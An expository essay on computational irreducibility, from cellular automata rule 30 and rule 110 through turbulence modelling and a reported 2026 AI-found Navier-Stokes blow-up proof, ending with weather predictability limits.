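The main theorem concerns rule 110. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that this rule is universal, as *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. (Some idealised fluid flows can compute too.)

Universality makes some long-run questions undecidable. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A starting row of rule 110 can encode any program, so no method can determine, for every starting row, whether the pattern that marks a stop will ever appear.

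This theorem applies only to questions about unlimited time, since anyone can find the state after a million steps by running them. It also covers all starting rows together, and many individual rows are easy to predict. For example, an all-white row stays white for ever. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar case in arithmetic. The Collatz problem is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1. John Conway proved in 1972 that a broad family of such problems is undecidable, but his proof does not settle this one.

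Much less is certain about rule 30. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists rule 30's universality as an open problem. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the rule's centre column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding cell n takes at least about n computational steps.

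The last of these is still unsettled, and a short cut would have to do more than beat simulation to settle it. The centre cell at step n depends on a triangle of earlier cells, so plain simulation takes about n² cell updates. For n = 1 million, that is a trillion updates. A method that took a billion would be a thousand times faster, but it would still leave Wolfram's question open because a billion is more than n.

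Two results from September 2026 rule out some simple possibilities. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles on a single colour, though it could still repeat with a longer period. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of n, starting with the last, and output cell n. Such a machine would be a short cut because it could find the billionth cell by reading only 30 digits. The first 131,072 cells of the column show that it would need at least 8,191 states. A larger machine or a different kind of method remains possible.

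Part of the difficulty is defining irreducibility exactly. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines a system as irreducible if nobody can compute its nth state without following essentially the same path as the simulation. The paper proves that no method is faster than simulation for these systems. It is not known whether rule 30 meets such a definition.

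### Hard cases and typical cases

Undecidability is a worst-case result. It means that no method works for every starting row, but a forecaster cares about typical rows, and the difficult ones may be elaborate constructions that never occur in practice.

Cryptographers define hardness by typical cases, because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases is useless. A function is one-way if it is easy to compute but any efficient method, given the output for a random input, almost always fails to find an input that produces it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that researchers believe several steps of rule 30 form a one-way function. Nobody has proved this, or even that one-way functions exist. The definition also concerns the difficulty of running a rule backwards, not of forecasting its later states.

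*Prediction* (2010) claims that a dynamical system drawn at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability 1. This claim is about typical systems rather than typical starting states. But nature may not resemble a random draw, and Hassabis's conjecture about natural patterns assumes that it does not.

### Networks trained on automata

In his 2024 essay, Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find short cuts by itself. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a run, the network had to predict the rest. Its predictions were accurate where the behaviour was simple but only roughly right where it was complicated. More training helped, but the gains seemed to be levelling off. A similar test on three bodies moving under gravity gave good results for simple paths and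 worse ones for tangled paths. Wolfram counts the three-body failure as evidence of irreducibility.

A neural network's failure to learn a task is weak evidence that the task is hard, because networks also fail at easy tasks. One step of the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, requires only counting each cell's eight neighbours. Yet Springer and Kenyon found in 2021 that standard image networks could not learn it reliably unless they were much wider than necessary, according to *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026). That paper attributes much of the difficulty to the activation function.

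*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tested separately whether a transformer could learn a rule and whether it could predict a later row without producing the rows between. Burtsev used random rules in which each cell depends on five cells instead of three, which gives about 4.3 billion possible rules, and tested the transformer on rules that were not in its training data. After seeing ten rows, it predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80% when it had to skip one row and to below 75% when it had to skip two or three. Even when Burtsev supplied the rule, accuracy was only about 75% for the longer jumps.

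Networks needed more layers to predict further ahead: 2 layers for one step, 4 for two, 7 for three and 10 for four. This suggests that they computed the steps one after another. But the experiment gave them little chance to learn a faster method. Only 32 of the 4.3 billion rules are pure sums like rule 102, so the 950,000 training examples almost certainly included none.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes a fairer comparison by keeping the task fixed and changing only the rule. Language models trained on 64-cell rows had to predict the state 48 steps after a random start. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and kept improving slowly on rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, but made no progress on rule 30. In a separate test with only 8 steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict forwards as well as possible, but not backwards.

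So typical rows of rule 30, not only specially constructed ones, are hard for this kind of learner. An ordinary program can easily compute 48 steps on 64 cells, though, since that takes only 3,072 cell updates. The models' failure to learn this procedure doesn't show that it has no short cut.

### Coarse-graining

All these tests ask for every cell, but physicists rarely need that much detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether a blurred picture of an automaton could follow a simpler rule. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map P that turns each block into a single cell, losing some information on the way. They also needed a rule B for the new, shorter row, such that

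P(A^N(a)) = B(P(a)) for every starting row a

Here A^N(a) is the row a after N steps of the original rule A. Running A for N steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and running B once. Anyone who wants only the blurred picture can then run B from the start. The equation has to hold exactly, so a choice of P fails if two rows look alike after blurring but their blurred rows differ N steps later.

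Rule 146 passes, although its output looks random. It makes a cell black only for the patterns 001, 100 and 111. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all three of its cells are black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, which need seven the step before that, which need nine. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a solid black region shrinks from both ends.

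Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid P and B for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that more computing power would solve these too, and *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) describes a better search method. The 240 successes include rule 110, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call irreducible because it is universal, and several others that may be irreducible, such as 54 and 146.

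How much this helps depends on what P throws away. These examples come from the 2004 letter and their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006):

| Rule | Block size | What P keeps | What the blurred row does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | The number of cars in the block | Shows jams, open road and free flow |
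| 146 | 3 | Whether the block is all black | Follows rule 128 |
| 110 | 5 | Whether the block is 01010 | Turns white after one step |
| 110 | 12 | 2,965 of 4,096 possible states | Keeps all the long-run behaviour |

For traffic, P keeps the information a driver would want. For rule 110 with blocks of five, it keeps almost nothing. The rule can never produce the pattern 01010, so the only prediction is that this pattern will be absent. With blocks of twelve, P merges only states whose differences have no later effect, but the behaviour remains just as complex.

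Rule 146 is a less obvious case. A block can be black after nine steps only if 21 particular cells all started black, and the chance of that from a random start is about one in two million. The blurred picture is exactly right, but it soon becomes almost entirely white. In the original row, changing a single detail that the blurring discards can cause differences that spread without limit and never die out.

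Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly every automaton passes the test if the blocks are large enough. Their evidence is numerical, and part of it comes from patterns that can never recur, as with 01010. A better example is Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 colours. One way of completing its rule table allows a coarse version with four colours that stay where they are and correctly track the lasting structures in the original.

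*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that irreducibility is "not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. Its example is the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey a one-line law. The example shows that irreducibility does not always rule out useful prediction, but it does not show that every system has such variables, or that they help with the question someone is asking. Even for rule 30, we can forecast that about half of a long stretch of the centre column will be black, but this predicts the colour of a particular cell no better than a coin toss.

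## Fluid dynamics: known equations and unsolved turbulence

Water and air in ordinary flow follow a pair of nineteenth-century equations named after Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes. Scientists know these equations, just as they know rule 30, but nobody has found a short and reliable way to use them to work out the effects of turbulence, the irregular swirling in most fast flows.

### The Navier-Stokes equations

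For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity (the fluid's resistance to shearing) and f any outside force per unit mass. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. Its left side is the parcel's acceleration. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate of change of velocity at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u is the rate of change due to the parcel moving to where the velocity is different. Water entering a narrow stretch of river speeds up because of the second term, even if the velocity at each point never changes.

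On the right-hand side of the first equation, the pressure term pushes the parcel from high pressure towards low, and the viscosity term pulls its speed towards that of its neighbours. The second equation requires as much fluid to leave any small volume as enters it.

The difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity multiplies its own gradient. This term transfers energy from large eddies to smaller ones, while viscosity smooths them out. The Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, compares the two effects for a flow of speed U, width L and kinematic viscosity ν. A stream of water one metre wide moving at one metre per second has a Reynolds number of about a million.

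Large eddies of size L and speed U pass energy to smaller ones at a rate of roughly ε = U³/L per unit of mass. Viscosity ν turns this energy into heat in eddies of size η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4), so L/η is about Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number. A simulation that resolves the smallest eddies in all three directions needs about Re^(9/4) grid points. For the stream, that means 32,000 points along each side and 3 × 10^13 in total, and storing one instant of the flow takes about a petabyte. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), so the total work grows as Re³. Doubling the speed of the stream therefore multiplies the work by eight.

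P. K. Yeung and colleagues reached this size in 2025, using a grid of 32,768³ points on the Frontier supercomputer. They simulated turbulence in a cube with no walls. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number of around 50 million, for which the same estimate gives 2 × 10^17 points.

### The closure problem

An aircraft designer needs only the average lift and drag, not the motion of every eddy. Averaging the flow is another case of coarse-graining, and it works if the averaged flow obeys a rule of its own. Osborne Reynolds tried to derive such a rule in 1895.

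He split each component of velocity into an average and a fluctuation, u_i = U_i + u_i′, where the fluctuation averages to zero. Most terms in the equation keep their form when averaged. The product of two velocities does not:

⟨u_i u_j⟩ = U_i U_j + ⟨u_i′u_j′⟩

If the speed at some point is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, its average is 2. The average of its square is 5, not 4, and the extra 1 comes from the fluctuations. With no outside force, the averaged equation is

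∂U_i/∂t + U_j ∂U_i/∂x_j = −(1/ρ)∂P/∂x_i + ν∇²U_i − ∂⟨u_i′u_j′⟩/∂x_j

where a repeated j means a sum over the three directions. The last term is new. It contains the Reynolds stress, ⟨u_i′u_j′⟩, which has six independent components, so there are now ten unknowns and only four equations. An equation for the Reynolds stress can be derived in the same way, but it contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, and the equation for those contains averages of four. The list never ends. This is the closure problem, and a formula that ends the list by guessing the missing terms is a closure, or turbulence model.

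Averaging works for the molecules of the air in a room because a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, far less than the distance over which the air's velocity changes. But turbulent eddies come in every size up to the width of the flow, so there is no similar gap in size between the details to average out and the larger pattern to keep.

Joseph Boussinesq had treated eddies as if they were molecules in 1877. In his closure, the stress is proportional to the gradient of the average velocity:

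−⟨u′v′⟩ = ν_t dU/dy

The eddy viscosity ν_t varies from place to place and from one flow to another, so it is not a property of the fluid. Engineering programs usually calculate it from one or two extra equations, with constants tuned to measurements.

### Kolmogorov's laws

In 1941 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov looked for a law of the smaller eddies alone. He considered eddies much smaller than the flow but still too large for viscosity to matter, and assumed that their statistics are the same everywhere and in every direction. Take two points a distance r apart, and let δu be the difference between their velocities along the line that joins them. Kolmogorov derived

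⟨(δu)³⟩ = −(4/5) ε r

This four-fifths law follows from the Navier-Stokes equations, with no constant to fit, if the rate of energy loss ε does not vanish as viscosity goes to zero. The minus sign means that energy moves from large eddies to small ones.

His theory also gives the energy E(k) in eddies of wavenumber k, which is inversely proportional to their size. If only ε and k matter, their units leave one possibility:

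E(k) = C ε^(2/3) k^(−5/3)

The constant C is about 1.5. Eddies a tenth of the size hold about 22% as much energy. Researchers have found this spectrum in wind tunnels, the atmosphere and tidal channels, so it at least approximately meets the definition of a simple law.

It cannot be exact for every statistic, because small eddies lose energy mostly in scattered, intense bursts, an effect called intermittency. Without these bursts, the average of |δu|^p would grow as r^(p/3) for every power p. Large values of p give more weight to the bursts, and for these values the measured exponents are smaller than p/3. In 1994, Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque proposed the corrected exponent p/9 + 2[1 − (2/3)^(p/3)].

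| Power p | Exponent without bursts | Measured exponent, approximately | She and Leveque's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 2.2 | 2.21 |

The formula is short and fits well, but She and Leveque derived it from assumptions about the shape of the bursts, not from the Navier-Stokes equations. It also covers only velocity differences along the line between the points. For velocity differences at right angles to that line, Kartik Iyer and colleagues found in large simulations in 2020 that the exponent stops rising at about 2. Intermittency changes the exponent of the energy spectrum only slightly, from −1.67 to about −1.70.

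### Two formulas for flow along a wall

Pipes and wings have walls, where Kolmogorov's assumption of sameness in every direction fails. Ludwig Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán found a different short law there around 1930. Let u_τ be a velocity calculated from the friction on the wall, and y the distance from it. At distances too large for viscosity to matter but small compared with the pipe, only u_τ and y are left, so the velocity gradient must be u_τ/(κy) for some constant κ. Integrating gives the logarithmic law of the wall:

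U⁺ = (1/κ) ln y⁺ + B

Here U⁺ = U/u_τ and y⁺ = y u_τ/ν, while κ is about 0.4 and B about 5.

In 1993 the mathematician Grigory Barenblatt argued that the Reynolds number never drops out completely. He proposed a power law instead:

U⁺ = (ln Re/√3 + 5/2) (y⁺)^(3/(2 ln Re))

The two look quite different on paper but are hard to tell apart in a pipe. With κ = 0.41, B = 5 and a Reynolds number of a million, they give these values:

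| y⁺ | Logarithmic law | Barenblatt's power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| 10,000 | 27.5 | 28.5 |

Adjusting κ and B can narrow these gaps further, so changing the Reynolds number is a better test. At y⁺ = 1,000, the logarithmic law predicts no change in U⁺, whereas Barenblatt's formula predicts that U⁺ rises 2.6% as the Reynolds number increases from one million to 35 million. The Princeton Superpipe, a pipe filled with compressed air, covered this range in the 1990s. Mark Zagarola and Alexander Smits concluded that a power law fits nearer the wall and a logarithm farther out. Barenblatt and his colleagues replied that roughness in the pipe had affected the fastest flows.

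Most engineers kept the logarithmic law. In 2013 Ivan Marusic and colleagues found that the law with κ = 0.39 fit measurements from boundary layers, a pipe and the atmosphere near the ground, within measurement error. Data from a single Reynolds number would have given a symbolic regression program little basis for selecting one formula over the other.

### Learned and symbolic closures

Neither Kolmogorov's laws nor the law of the wall gives the Reynolds stress behind a car or over a stalled wing. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to learn it from detailed simulations that capture every fluctuation, so the stress can be calculated directly.

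Julia Ling and colleagues trained a neural network of this kind in 2016. It takes in how the average flow stretches and rotates at a point and outputs coefficients for ten fixed mathematical building blocks, so turning the coordinate axes does not change the predicted stress. They trained it on six flows and tested it on flow in a square duct and in a channel with a wavy floor. In the duct, the network predicted the weak swirls in the corners, which Boussinesq's closure cannot produce.

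Symbolic regression can express the same coefficients as formulas. In 2016, Jack Weatheritt and Richard Sandberg found such formulas with an evolutionary algorithm. In 2020, Martin Schmelzer and colleagues built them from a library of terms with a penalty for complexity, much as SINDy does. Their formulas also improved predictions for flow over a row of hills at more than three times the training Reynolds number. This tested the formulas outside their training range, though the hills had the same shape.

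A closure that matches the turbulent stress closely can still predict the velocity badly. Jin-Long Wu and colleagues showed in 2019 that errors below 0.5% in the stress can cause errors of up to 35% in the average velocity. In a fast channel flow, turbulence may carry 99% of the total stress and viscosity 1%. The velocity gradient depends on the viscous part, so an error of 0.5% in the turbulent part matters because it is about half as large as the whole viscous part. Some teams therefore run the flow solver with each candidate closure and score the resulting velocities, which takes longer but tests what engineers will use.

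In *An Old-Fashioned Framework for Machine Learning in Turbulence Modeling* (2023), Philippe Spalart, who co-developed one of the most widely used conventional closures, judged machine learning "not yet successful" in turbulence modelling. He attributed many unusable proposals to mathematical or physical errors or to severe overfitting. He also argued that some requirements for a closure come from analysing its equations and cannot be learned from data alone. His main example is the outer edge of a turbulent region, where a badly built closure can behave wrongly even if it matches the data inside the region.

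Later work addresses part of this criticism by restricting what the program may change. Chenyu Wu and Yufei Zhang reported in 2024 that learned corrections for separated flow, in which the stream breaks away from a surface, often worsen predictions where the flow stays attached. They added a switch that turns the correction off near walls where the flow is attached, then used symbolic regression to express the correction as a formula. In 2025 Mourad Oulghelou, Paola Cinnella and colleagues trained separate symbolic closures for channels, separated flows and jets, and used another model to blend them according to local conditions. The blend worked on a flat plate, behind a hump and on an airfoil close to stalling. These flows were all two-dimensional and much simpler than the flow around a complete aircraft.

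Such patches improve engineering forecasts, but a set of specialized models with a rule for switching between them is not a simple law of turbulence. A closure has to work for shapes that nobody has built yet, whereas a learned weather model only has to work for Earth.

Reported gains in speed also need to be read with care, because a fair comparison uses the best ordinary solver at the same accuracy. Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that a learned correction made simulations of two-dimensional turbulence 40 to 80 times faster at equal accuracy. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method on equations related to fluids, and found that 60 of them had used a weak baseline.

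### Whether the equations can break down

Closures are built on the Navier-Stokes equations. Mathematicians ask a more basic question about these equations, whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, or blow-up, in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but he could not show that they stay smooth.

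A fixed amount of total energy does not prevent a flow from concentrating in ever smaller and faster whirls. This is because shrinking any unforced solution by a factor λ and multiplying its speed by λ gives another solution with only 1/λ of the energy.

In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) made this obstacle precise. He replaced the term (u·∇)u with an altered version that also conserves energy and obeys essentially the same upper bounds, and showed that solutions of the altered equation can blow up. Any proof that real flows stay smooth must therefore use some finer property of (u·∇)u than these bounds and energy conservation.

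Tao designed his blow-up like a machine that passes its energy to a smaller copy of itself at the right moment. He suggested that a real fluid might do the same if someone could build logic gates out of pure flow. In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues showed that idealised fluids can at least compute, by constructing a steady flow without viscosity in which the path of a single particle carries out the steps of a universal computer. So no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever enter a certain region.

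The flow is set in a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry Cardona and colleagues chose to make the computation possible. The velocity at each point never changes, so the flow is not turbulent, and the computation needs an exact starting position. The result shows that fluid motion can be undecidable, but it is little evidence that the flow of water in a pipe is irreducible.

Researchers were already using machine learning to search for singularities before the events of 2026. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Yongji Wang and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, looked for blow-ups that the slightest disturbance would prevent. Ordinary simulation cannot find these because rounding errors push the flow off course. They instead looked for flows that keep their shape as they shrink, which let them solve for one fixed profile rather than follow a changing flow.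 They trained neural networks to satisfy the equation for that profile and refined some of the solutions until only hardware rounding errors remained. They found new families of unstable blow-ups in several simpler fluid equations, and a short empirical formula that links the speed of blow-up to the number of ways the flow is unstable. The blow-ups were numerical candidates, not proofs, and none was for the Navier-Stokes equations.

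### OpenAI's singularity proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling the question. Its official description contains four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
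| C | Unlimited | A smooth force is allowed | Some smooth flow breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | A smooth force is allowed | Some smooth flow breaks down |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches infinite speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The accompanying paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, claims this for every positive viscosity.

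The problem would be trivial if the force f could be anything. Someone could take any flow that blows up, substitute it into the equation and set f equal to the remainder. It is hard to keep f smooth up to and beyond the blow-up, because individual terms of the equation become infinite and have to cancel.

In the proof, fluid spirals into a vortex and escapes along its axis, and the vortex becomes thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the vortex core's width is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its top speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and slightly more than 100 times faster. Its energy, which is proportional to τ^(1/2−3h), falls to little more than a hundredth of its earlier value.

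In the ring where the core of this vortex meets the slower fluid outside, the momentum does not balance, and the force needed to make up the difference would become infinite. The construction therefore adds small ripples around the ring, which grow because of the shear in the vortex and are later damped by viscosity. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but the products of their velocities do not, so the ripples carry momentum and cancel the infinite part. This is the same effect as the Reynolds stress in the closure problem. Further corrections leave a remainder that stays smooth, which becomes the outside force.

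The basic strategy is older than the AI systems. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on forced blow-ups, and Tao (2026) explains their method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start from a smooth forced flow and, just before the blow-up time, add a finer, faster-varying correction that barely changes the force. Then they add a still finer one, and so on. The limit is a singular flow with a non-singular force.

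OpenAI says it started the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of Clay's prize problems. It gave some groups of agents the statements that flows stay smooth, and other groups the statements that they break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, a blow-up without any force in the Euler equations (the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity), in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier-Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, which NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) prices at $6 million to $10 million.

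### Checking the proof

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. The Lean code compiled, and Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the community seemed to agree the result was correct. Lean checks only the proof's steps, so people still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one Clay asked about.

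The written proof is in worse condition. Gómez-Serrano said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found places where the paper claims more than Lean had proved, including an estimate in Lemma 8.6 (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). The paper could therefore be wrong even if the Lean code is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two different proofs.

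Clay has not made a final decision. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

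The result is strong evidence that AI can speed up a search when a fast verifier exists. Lean could reject a wrong argument within hours, whereas testing a proposed turbulence closure requires wind tunnels and expensive simulations for one shape after another. The gain in human understanding was smaller. Tao regards solving such problems as a stand-in for the real goal, mathematical insight.

### The credit dispute

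Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with several AI tools, including OpenAI's. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released forced blow-up results for the Euler equations and two simpler fluid models. Tao thought their method would very likely extend to Navier-Stokes.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their approach. He also said the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge as a collaborator. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, because it believed the pair had also solved Navier-Stokes. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, speaking at a press briefing,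 denied using the pair's prompts, models or proof.

Training data was also a concern because Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI first wrote that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Hindustan Times reports that the company later conducted its own investigation and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. No outside investigator has confirmed this.

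OpenAI's Euler result needs no force, whereas the pair's does. The Navier-Stokes proof is closer to the pair's work, and Howlett describes its method as similar to theirs. That similarity is compatible with independent discovery, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But the rumour was useful information. OpenAI says it launched the effort partly because it had heard that such problems were being solved, so the 88 hours do not measure how long the system would have taken to choose this problem and method unprompted.

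### Flow without a force

A proof of statement C does not disprove statement A, which concerns flows with no outside force. Removing the force is harder because no force term is left to absorb the leftover error, so the error must be exactly zero.

Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof of this stronger result on 20 November 2026. Tao (2026) describes their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster first used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then used rigorous error estimates to show that an exact solution lies close to it. Buckmaster had also taken part in the 2025 search for self-similar profiles, which had a similar aim. Also on 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof, with a Lean version,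 of an unforced blow-up for the Euler equations.

The Navier-Stokes paper is 79 pages long and has a Lean version, though Tao writes that it still needs work to become a properly written proof. More seriously, one key step depends on a file of numerical data. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the file had not been released, and that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the Lean theorem states the real problem. For now the unforced result is a credible claim. If it holds, and the starting flow meets Clay's conditions, statement A is false.

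### What a singularity means for turbulence

Even a complete proof would leave engineers' calculations much as they are. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the prize problem concerns theoretical properties of solutions that matter little in practice, and that people have solved the equations numerically for decades. The number of grid points would still grow as Re^(9/4), and the averaged equations would still have more unknowns than equations.

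The vortex could not keep shrinking without limit in a real fluid, either. In water, if the core had a Reynolds number of about 10, its speed would reach the speed of sound, 1,500 metres per second, when the core was about 7 nanometres wide, or some 25 molecules. At that speed and size, water can no longer be treated as incompressible or continuous, so the equations no longer apply.

The blow-up is also a worst case, like the undecidable starting rows of rule 110. Statement C requires only one flow that breaks down, and OpenAI's agents designed theirs with great care, whereas the problem of turbulence is to explain how typical flows behave.

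Kolmogorov's four-fifths law assumes that a turbulent flow keeps losing energy at a steady rate however small its viscosity becomes. Experiments support this assumption, but nobody has derived it from the Navier-Stokes equations. In 1949 Lars Onsager suggested that a fluid with no viscosity could lose energy if its velocity were rough enough, meaning that velocity differences between points a distance r apart shrink no faster than r^(1/3), the exponent in Kolmogorov's theory. Philip Isett proved in 2018 that such flows can fail to conserve energy. Nobody knows whether ordinary smooth flows approach that state as their viscosity goes to zero. A single vortex that blows up at one point does not settle the question.

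## Weather forecasting: learned prediction and a limit estimated in advance

The atmosphere also obeys the Navier-Stokes equations, with extra terms for heat, moisture and the Earth's rotation. Forecasters have solved approximate versions of these equations by computer since the 1950s. In 1969, decades before neural networks could forecast the weather, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated how far ahead anyone could ever forecast it.

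### Lorenz's series

In Wolfram's row of coloured cells, a good enough measurement allows a forecast any distance into the future. Lorenz argued that this is not true of the atmosphere, because it contains eddies of every size. If a forecaster observes only eddies larger than 400 km, the unknown motion of smaller ones soon disturbs eddies twice their size, which disturb still larger ones, until the forecast is wrong about whole weather systems. Observing finer detail delays this by the time errors take to spread from the new smallest observed scale to the old one.

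That delay is roughly the time an eddy takes to turn over once, which is its size L divided by its speed. In Kolmogorov's theory the speed is proportional to L^(1/3), so the turnover time is proportional to L^(2/3). An eddy half as large turns over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time. If the first halving of scale adds a time T to the forecast, all further halvings together give

T + 0.63T + 0.63²T + ... = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T

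Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the first halving adds 10 hours:

| Finest scale observed | Hours added | Total hours gained |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 10 | 10 |
| 100 km | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| 50 km | 4.0 | 20.3 |
| 25 km | 2.5 | 22.8 |
| 12.5 km | 1.6 | 24.3 |
| No lower limit | | 27.0 |

Each halving needs four times as many weather stations on the ground, so gaining the last 1.6 hours in the table takes 256 times as many stations as gaining the first 10 hours.

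Lorenz calculated how errors grow at scales from the Earth's circumference down to about 40 metres. He concluded that forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

The result depends on how energy is distributed across scales. If energy falls off with wavenumber k as k^(−3) instead of Kolmogorov's k^(−5/3), large and small eddies turn over in the same time, so every halving adds the same amount of time and the total has no limit. Aircraft measurements published in 1985 showed the steeper spectrum at scales above roughly 400 km and Kolmogorov's below, so the shrinking series applies only to the smaller scales.

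Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim also cite later critics, who point out that Lorenz's simplified equations lack the processes that drive real storms. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. All of these figures are estimates from models, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from slightly different starting conditions.

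### Training on forty years of weather

A learned weather model trains on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill in the gaps. This is most often ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which gives wind, temperature, humidity and pressure over the whole globe. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to ERA5. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as input, so a ten-day forecast in 6-hour steps takes 40 rounds.

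Earlier researchers doubted that records of past weather could ever be enough for forecasting, and one estimate put the requirement at about 10³⁰ years of data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the archive for a near-copy of today's weather and reads off what happened next. A neural network instead learns a smooth rule for going from one state to the next, and it can use what it learned about a storm in one region to forecast a similar storm elsewhere.

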